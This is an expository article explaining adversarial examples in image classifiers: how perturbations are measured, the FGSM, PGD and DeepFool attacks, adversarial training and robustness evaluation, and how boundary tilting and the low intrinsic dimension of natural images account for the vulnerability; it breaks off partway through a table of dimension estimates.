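# Why adversarial examples exist in neural classifiers: small perturbations and the low-dimensional structure of data

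## What is an adversarial example, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Researchers have studied the effect mostly in images and neural networks, although simpler classifiers share the weakness. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the categories of the large labelled collection ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then changed the pixel values up or down, all by the same tiny amount, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person, the two images look the same. The change was about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and according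 to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), it is too small for a standard PNG file to record.

A classifier receives an image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The length of the list, $n$, is called the ambient dimension. A 32 by 32 colour image, as in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has $n = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$. The classifier computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and its decision $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It differs from the distance to the decision boundary, because multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

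Most attacks also need a gradient. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the right label $y$. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how quickly the loss changes as each pixel value increases. These $n$ slopes form the gradient with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, computes this one just as efficiently.

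### Norms and energy

Write the altered image as $x' = x + \delta$, so that $\delta$ is the perturbation. Its size depends on the ruler. The $\ell_2$ or Euclidean norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_0$ "norm" (strictly speaking it isn't one) counts the values that change at all. Mean squared error per pixel value is $\|\delta\|_2^2 / n$. Here is how three perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image come out:

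| Change | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_0$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.031 | 3,072 | 0.00098 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1.73 | 1 | 3 | 0.00098 |
| Every value moves by 2.3/255 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 3,072 | 0.00008 |

The first two perturbations have almost the same Euclidean length, but one is a faint grain over the whole picture and the other is a single bright dot. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows the grain but not the dot. A uniform mid-grey image of this format has length 27.7, so a perturbation of length 1.74 is about 6% as long.

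Euclidean lengths are not comparable across image sizes. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 in a 224 by 224 colour image gives a perturbation of length 12.2, seven times the length for a 32 by 32 colour image, yet the change is no easier to see. Dividing the squared length by $n$ gives the mean squared error, which removes that effect. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) use this measure to compare resolutions in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. One of their undefended classifiers sorts 400 by 400 photographs of vegetable seeds. A mean squared error of $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly, which is a root-mean-square change of about a tenth of one grey level.

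"Perturbation energy" means the norm of $\delta$, which is Euclidean unless another norm is named. Signal engineers often use "energy" for the squared length instead, which is 0.25 for a perturbation of length 0.5.

The usual limits for benchmark tests are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses these limits because perturbations within them should not change an image's true label. No norm matches human perception well. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large $\ell_2$ difference that nobody would notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits are a poor match for real attackers, but defend them by arguing that a classifier that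 fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Two attack problems

An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The solution is the minimal perturbation, and its length is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image with a different label. In the targeted version the attacker also chooses which wrong label to produce. Alternatively the attacker fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

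$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y).$$

Solving the minimal problem exactly would determine whether an adversarial example exists within any given budget, but the fixed-budget problem is easier to build into training.

Both formulations date from 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and posed the minimal problem of finding the smallest perturbation that makes a network assign a chosen target label. They could not solve it exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target label, and searched over the weight. They made AlexNet, then a leading image network, classify various photographs as ostriches with an average root-mean-square change of 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255.

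One comparison used MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The effect of a change therefore depends heavily on its direction as well as its size.

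The fixed-budget problem appears in work on security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score, moving the point back whenever it went beyond the permitted distance. They made a linear classifier classify a "3" as a "7". They also attacked malicious-PDF detection based on keyword counts. An attacker can add keywords to a file but can't safely remove them, and adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. *Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey by Yuan, He and colleagues, traces the idea back further, to Dalvi and colleagues' analysis of spam filtering as a game between sender and filter. It also notes that people could easily tell Biggio's altered digits from real ones. Szegedy and colleagues went further by showing that the change could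 be invisible and by finding such a change for every image they tried.

### Three definitions of success

"Gets it wrong" is ambiguous. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what the new decision $f(x')$ must differ from. Let $c(x)$ be the true label of $x$.

- Changed prediction: $f(x') \neq f(x)$. The classifier's answer has moved, whether or not it was right to begin with.
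- Error region: $f(x') \neq c(x')$. The answer is wrong for the new input.
- Corrupted instance: $f(x') \neq c(x)$. The answer differs from the true label of the original input.

All three tests agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, but either condition can fail. A classifier that labels every image "panda" has no adversarial examples by the changed-prediction test, yet it fails the corrupted-instance test on every gibbon. A perfect classifier has no error region, but its prediction still changes at the borders between true categories, so an image close to such a border has a changed-prediction example nearby.

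The definitions differ little for accurate networks and invisible changes, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe, and experimenters mostly ignore the differences. They also have a practical reason to do so. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the error-region test usually can't be run because nobody has labelled the perturbed images. The choice of definition matters a good deal in theorems, since a proof that relies on the error region does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The minimal perturbation is defined by a change in the prediction, while robust accuracy compares the prediction with the original label.

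### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the input, no other perturbation within the same $\ell_\infty$ budget would increase it more than the fast gradient sign perturbation. On MNIST, a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ is visible but leaves the digits readable. At that size, the fast gradient sign perturbation gave one network an error rate of 89.4%.

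Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time. If a step exceeds the budget, PGD moves the point back to the nearest permitted one, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each coordinate's total change to $\pm\varepsilon$. Attackers often repeat the run from several random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

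Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. For each batch of images, the trainer runs an attack against the network as it currently stands, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their original labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

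where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, giving equal weight to clean and FGSM-perturbed digits, and the error fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ in every pixel. This left the error at 86.2%, so the benefit came almost entirely from the direction of the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem and kept 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

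### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Those last two figures are robust accuracies, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when the attacker may add any perturbation within the budget. Computing this share exactly means accounting for every allowed perturbation, which Croce and colleagues note is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still classifies correctly.

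A successful attack proves that a classifier can be fooled on an image, since anyone can check the altered image, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 50%, but the true value could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Certification methods give a lower bound, often a very loose one, by proving for particular images that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer.

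Classifiers have more than once looked more robust than they were. Defensive distillation, a training technique, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time. A common cause is that the gradient vanishes even though the decision boundary hasn't moved. Biggio and colleagues had already seen this in their PDF detectors, where neural networks looked much more robust than linear classifiers, largely because the score was so flat that the attack stalled.

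*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a clear example of an attack failing on a vulnerable network. The scores of a defended CIFAR-10 network were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to 1 and the gradient of the loss to zero, so PGD had no gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions. The paper's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Tested on more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but two, and of 13 by more than ten percentage points.

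Researchers now usually measure robustness with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, so this figure too is an upper bound. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a sanity check for new defences, in which evaluators build a deliberately vulnerable version of the defence and run the same attack on it. If the attack fails on that version, its failure against the original is poor evidence of robustness.

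### Sparse signals and sparse perturbations

The word "sparse" has two uses in this literature that are easy to confuse. One describes the perturbation $\delta$ in pixel coordinates, where a sparse perturbation changes few pixels and so has a small $\ell_0$ norm. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) studies the extreme case, in which a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 image is altered.

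A sparse signal is an image $x$ that can be built from a few elements, called atoms, of a large fixed set called a dictionary. None of its pixels has to be zero. If the dictionary consists of wave patterns, for example, a picture of one smooth ripple needs only one atom, although nearly every pixel in it is non-zero. A single bright dot occupies only one pixel but needs waves of every frequency. A theorem that assumes sparse signals may therefore allow perturbations that change every pixel, and an attack that changes only one pixel does not require the image to be sparse.

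## Why can a perturbation of little energy change the decision?

The minimal perturbation of a linear classifier has an exact formula, so it makes sense to start there. With two classes, one score is enough:

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b.$$

The classifier picks one class when $g(x)$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so $|g(x)|$ is the margin of a correctly classified image. Adding $\delta$ to any image changes $g(x)$ by $w \cdot \delta$. The attacker therefore needs the smallest $\delta$ for which $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$, which puts the image exactly on the boundary. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction changes the decision.

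By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, with equality only when $\delta$ lies along $w$. The minimal perturbation in the Euclidean norm is therefore

$$\delta^* = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary changes every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Its size is $|g(x)| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both formulas, which ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

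If an input is the size of a CIFAR-10 image ($n = 3{,}072$), every weight is +1 or −1, and the score is 10, then $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55.4$ and $\|w\|_1 = 3{,}072$. The minimal perturbation has length $10/55.4 = 0.18$, about 0.65% of the length of a mid-grey image. It changes each value by $10/3{,}072 = 0.0033$, which is less than one grey level in 255. An attacker who has to save the image with whole grey levels could reduce the score to zero by moving 2,550 of the values by one level each, because these negligible changes all push the score in the same direction.

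Random noise of the same length moves the score much less, because the terms $w_i\delta_i$ are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. Noise of length $r$ typically moves the score by about $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $r\|w\|_2$. In the example, noise must have length 10, about 55 times the length of the minimal perturbation, to typically move the score by 10. This is a root-mean-square change of 46 grey levels per value. Even then, only about one draw in six changes the decision, because half the draws move the score in the wrong direction and many of the others move it too little.

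### From linear classifiers to networks

A network's scores are not linear in the input, but near any given image a linear function approximates them. DeepFool, an attack introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current image, it replaces each class score with its tangent, the linear function that has the same value and gradient there. It uses these tangents to estimate the distance to the boundary with each rival class, then steps to the nearest boundary. For class $k$, this distance is the gap between its score and the original class's score, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, so the nearest boundary need not be the one with the runner-up class. If the label hasn't changed, DeepFool recomputes the gradients and steps again. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary, where the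 two scores are tied.

The perturbations DeepFool found were 20% as long as the image for a small convolutional network on MNIST, 2.3% for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.19% for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. Fast gradient sign perturbations for GoogLeNet were about 25 times longer, partly because the comparison used the same $\varepsilon$ for every image, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that DeepFool finds the shortest perturbation that changes the decision, so its lengths are upper bounds on the distance to the boundary.

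A lower bound comes from limiting how fast the margin can change. Suppose that moving the input by a distance $t$ never changes the margin $M$ by more than $Kt$. Such a $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. The decision can't change until the margin has fallen to zero, so

$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{M(x)}{K}.$$

For a linear classifier, the smallest valid $K$ is $\|w\|_2$, and the bound is exact. A good $K$ is harder to find for a network. One option is to multiply together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. But if ten layers can each stretch a vector threefold, the product is 59,049, and a margin of 10 then guarantees only that perturbations shorter than about 0.00017 cannot change the decision. Hardly any direction is stretched by the maximum factor at every layer, so the true distance to the decision boundary is usually much longer.

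### Random noise and the fragile direction

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) connects random noise and deliberate attack by letting the attacker search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. If $m = n$, this is the ordinary attack, and if $m = 1$, the attacker can only move along one random line. For a linear classifier, a random subspace captures about a fraction $m/n$ of the squared length of $w$. A step in the best direction within the subspace therefore changes the classifier's output by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ times as much as an equal step along $w$, so the perturbation has to be about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs only about ten times the minimal length, which may still be too small to see.

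Their theorem extends this to curved boundaries, provided that the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where this ball is smallest. The condition is very demanding at realistic sizes. With $n = 3{,}072$, a distance of 0.18 and a single random line, the radius must be more than 2,700, while the cube that holds every possible image of this format measures 55 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the measurements are better evidence. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each and subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. On average, the perturbations were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. In one demonstration, a perturbation built only from shifted and rescaled copies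 of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed the network's answer, although the words were invisible in the altered image.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) obtained the same $\sqrt{n}$ gap for linear classifiers with random weights under both kinds of noise, and found that the predictions also held for image networks.

So testing a classifier with random noise says little about how close the boundary is. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put a number on this. If a flat boundary passes at distance $\epsilon$ from an image, and the tester draws a point uniformly from a ball of radius $r \ge \epsilon$ around the image, the chance of landing on the far side is at most

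$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

With $n = 3{,}072$ and noise twice as long as the minimal perturbation, this is below $10^{-190}$.

They also trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. The networks typically got 96% of test images right, and a small attack succeeded on 90% of the images. For each vulnerable image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations. When these were up to twice as long as the attack they had found, at least one changed the decision on 0.17% of the vulnerable images. That share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For two ImageNet networks, whose inputs have 49 times as many values, random perturbations ten times as long as the attack changed the decision on only 2.5% and 1.4% of images.

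The general pattern fits the theorem, but the 41% is far higher than the theorem allows. At ten times the distance, the formula allows about one success in ten million draws, or a one-in-5,000 chance of any success in a set of 2,000. Curved boundaries could explain the difference. A more mundane possibility is that the true distances were shorter than the recorded ones, since the experiment measured the smallest successful step along only one attack direction per image. A flat boundary about 40% closer than recorded would give roughly the observed rate. Sutton and colleagues also tried adding heavy noise during training, which reduced accuracy considerably and did little to make the networks less susceptible to attack.

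### Does a larger input make the problem worse?

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the linear case into a general explanation of adversarial examples. If the $n$ weights have average magnitude $a$, an $\ell_\infty$ change of $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon a n$, which grows in proportion to $n$ even when $\varepsilon$ is too small to see. Deep networks share this weakness because their designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which makes training easier. One example is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This explanation doesn't depend on the extreme nonlinearity that Szegedy and colleagues had suspected, or on the pockets of error they had imagined scattered through image space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals.

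"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports the linear explanation partly by showing that simple linear models fail too. A logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error under fast gradient sign perturbations of 0.25. The success of the fast gradient sign method on deep networks is also evidence, because the method computes the gradient once and extrapolates linearly. One gradient would not be enough if the scores curved sharply between an image and its perturbed copy, yet perturbations of 0.1 in preprocessed pixel units gave a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 an error rate of 87%.

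The attacker's total effect grows more slowly than in proportion to $n$, because weights get smaller as the input grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) made this correction in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Training usually starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total effect grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for networks of any depth, with nearly any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs. The proof assumes that the random weights are independent and that ReLUs switch off half their inputs regardless of the weights. It doesn't cover networks with residual connections, and it applies only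 to networks before training.

To see what happens after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with the same number of weights at each size. The enlarged images contain no new information, and accuracy was the same at every size. But the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient, which determines how much an $\ell_\infty$ attack can raise the loss, grew like $\sqrt{n}$, and the share of images on which a PGD attack changed the label grew with it. Adversarial training weakened this trend and, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall, eliminated it.

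Tanay and Griffin (2016) argued in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that high dimension alone can't be the cause. The attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs $n$, but so does the score, and only their ratio matters. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels, and again at 200 by 200, with a little noise added. The larger images had about fifty times as many pixels, but the error was 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of the digits took perturbations of length 4.6 and 31 respectively, both about 0.16 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

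This can be reconciled with the result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, because how fast the score grows with the number of inputs depends on how the weights line up with the image. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, as before training, the terms of $w \cdot x$ mostly cancel, and the score grows more slowly than the attacker's effect on it. If $w$ is a template of the difference between the classes, the terms add up in the score as they do in the perturbation, and the ratio stays the same. The weights in the digit experiment were such a template, and looked much like the average 3 minus the average 7. Adding inputs makes the classifier more vulnerable to the extent that it gives them weight that doesn't help separate the classes. Strong adversarial training discourages such weight, which would explain why it removed the trend in the enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

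Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary. That perturbation has length 35, and a person couldn't name the class of the resulting image either. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension together aren't sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

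### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary that separates the data well can tilt in the directions of low variance and still misclassify few points, because the data don't extend far in those directions. Tilting brings the boundary closer to all the data points, so a smaller perturbation can change the decision.

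A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and its sign determines the true class, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.001 and is unrelated to the class. The sensible score is $g = x_1$, which puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from the point (1, 0). If the classifier uses $g = x_1 + 6.3\,x_2$ instead, the extra term is typically about 0.006, so the scores barely change. But the length of the weight vector rises from 1 to 6.4, which reduces the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary to $1/6.4 = 0.16$.

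In geometric terms the boundary has tilted by 81 degrees. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin derive the share of points that change label when the tilt goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_2}{v_1}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right],$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances along the two coordinates. With the variances of the example, 1 and $10^{-6}$, going from 9 to 81 degrees changes 0.2% of the labels. Accuracy therefore gives almost no warning. The minimal perturbation is short in absolute terms, but nearly all of it runs along the second coordinate, where 0.154 is 154 standard deviations. Natural data would essentially never contain such a point. If the second coordinate didn't vary at all, the boundary could tilt to any angle short of 90 degrees without changing a single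 label.

In their experiments with linear classifiers, overfitting tilted the boundary. They replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with noise, so that no classifier could get everything right on new data. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every training image, the weight vector stayed within 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted all the training data, including the noise, by tilting its weight vector 87 degrees from that line. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random speckle, as GoogLeNet's do. On the 3s and 7s, the angle grew from 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the regularisation, and test error was lowest somewhere in between.

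The most extreme case came from a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. This step amplified directions in which the digits varied only through rounding error. The resulting classifier had a test error of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ could change its decision.

Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that their explanation extends to deep networks. If overfitting were the whole cause, ordinary remedies for it should help, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout (switching off random units during training), pretraining and averaging several models did not reduce vulnerability much. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of the tilt in networks, though other features of training might still produce it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training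 works by removing the tilt.

### Comparing the learned boundary with the true one

A short distance to the boundary isn't necessarily a fault. An image that really is halfway between two classes ought to be near it. Petersen and Zech (2025), in the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, include linear classifiers in their chapter on adversarial examples, and for these the condition for a genuine error is simple. Suppose that the true classes also have a flat boundary, and that a correctly classified image lies at distance $d$ from the learned boundary and $D$ from the true one. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two weight vectors, less than 90 degrees. Walking straight to the learned boundary brings the image closer to the true one by $d\cos\theta$. The true label therefore survives the walk if

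$$D > d\cos\theta,$$

and a step slightly beyond the learned boundary then gives an adversarial example.

If the two boundaries coincide, as they do for the half-black, half-white classifier, then $D = d$ and $\theta = 0$, so the condition fails and every change of decision is also a change of true class. For the point (1, 0) in the tilted example, $D = 1$ while $d\cos\theta$ is only 0.024, so the image crosses the learned boundary long before it gets near the true one. A classifier is fragile in this sense when its weight vector is long because of components the true distinction doesn't use.

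### Changing only a few pixels

The linear argument relies on adding up thousands of tiny effects, so it doesn't explain attacks that change only a handful of pixels. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) relate the number of pixels needed to the number of classes. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions. With ten classes, there are ten scores, and ten freely adjustable pixels are generally enough to move them in any direction within a region. The attacker moves the scores step by step towards those of an image from the target class, using one extra pixel to cross the boundaries between regions. Each pixel counts only once, however many times it changes. On MNIST, changing the same 11 of 784 pixels was enough to make the network classify a 7 as any other digit, while the search with 10 pixels failed. But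 the argument puts no limits on pixel values, which can go beyond the range a screen could show. Shamir and colleagues also note that it doesn't carry over to perturbations measured by Euclidean length, because many small steps can add up to a long one.

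## In what sense are natural images low-dimensional?

Boundary tilting requires directions in which the data hardly vary, and natural images seem to have many. Choosing the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random almost always produces coloured static, because the pixels of a real photograph depend heavily on one another. Far fewer numbers than pixels should therefore be enough to describe a photograph. But "low-dimensional" can mean several things, and theorems about adversarial examples assume different ones.

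### A subspace, a curved surface or many small subspaces

In the simplest model, all the data lie in one linear subspace, a flat set through the origin. For example, three-pixel images whose second and third pixels are always equal lie in such a subspace. (5, 2, 2) and (1, 4, 4) are possible images, and so is their sum, (6, 6, 6). Two numbers describe every image, so the intrinsic dimension is 2, and the images do not vary along the direction (0, 1, −1). In general, $x = Bz$, where $B$ is a fixed $n \times d$ matrix and $z$ holds the $d$ numbers that vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) assumes this model.

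A manifold looks flat from close up but can curve. For example, if a row of 100 pixels has one white pixel and the rest are black, one number, the white pixel's position, describes the whole image. Yet the 100 possible images don't lie on a line. The average of two of them has two grey pixels and isn't in the set. As vectors, the images are all perpendicular to each other, so the smallest subspace that contains them has 100 dimensions. They are separate points, but a white dot sliding smoothly from pixel to pixel would trace a curve through them. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses a larger example, the dSprites images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but only the shape's size, orientation and two position coordinates vary, so the images of each shape form a four-dimensional manifold.

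The sparse model uses a dictionary of $m$ atoms, the columns of a matrix $D$. Every image is $x = D\alpha$, where at most $k$ entries of $\alpha$ are non-zero. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and each image may use at most two. Each of the six pairs spans a plane, so the data lie on six planes through the origin. The images (5, 2, 2) = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0) both lie on these planes. Their sum, (5, 3, 2), does not, because every image in this set has a zero pixel or two equal pixels. The number of subspaces grows quickly. A dictionary of 128 atoms for 8 by 8 patches, with three atoms per patch, gives 341,376 three-dimensional subspaces, which together can span all 64 dimensions.

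These differences affect boundary tilting. In the linear model, no image uses a direction outside the subspace, so a flat boundary can tilt towards it without changing any labels. In the sparse model, the unused directions differ from image to image. Moving (5, 2, 2) slightly along (0, 1, −1) takes it out of the set, but (0, 3, 7) stays in the set after the same move. Tilting a flat boundary towards (0, 1, −1) could therefore mislabel images like (0, 3, 7).

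### Estimating the dimension

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 of these directions, called principal components, account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, the numbers are 86 and 153.

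The participation ratio avoids choosing a cut-off. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th component, it is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 10. Large variances dominate the ratio. If one direction accounts for 30% of the total variance, the ratio can't exceed $1/0.3^2 \approx 11$, however many directions share the rest. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found a ratio of about 10 for each CIFAR-10 class. The ratio was about 20 for ImageNet classes, whose images have 49 times as many values.

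Both measures treat the data as flat, so they can greatly overestimate the dimension of a curved set. The single white pixel has one degree of freedom, its position, but if all positions are equally likely, the participation ratio is 99.

Nearest-neighbour methods look at small neighbourhoods instead. In a $d$-dimensional set, the number of data points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^d$, so the distances to the nearest few neighbours reveal $d$. If $r_j$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the maximum-likelihood estimate at $x$ from $k$ neighbours is

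$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) took the harmonic mean of these estimates over each dataset. With $k$ between 3 and 20, they obtained dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

A simpler version uses only the ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest. This ratio exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-d}$, so its median is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for a curve but only 1.035 for a 20-dimensional set. Salvatore and colleagues used this version to estimate about 20 dimensions per CIFAR-10 class. Haldar, Xing and Song estimated 32 for CIFAR-10 as a whole in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024). They also tried principal component analysis within small neighbourhoods.

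| Method | Source | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 90% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 98 | 86 |
| Components for 95% of variance | Melamed and colleagues | 216 | 153 |
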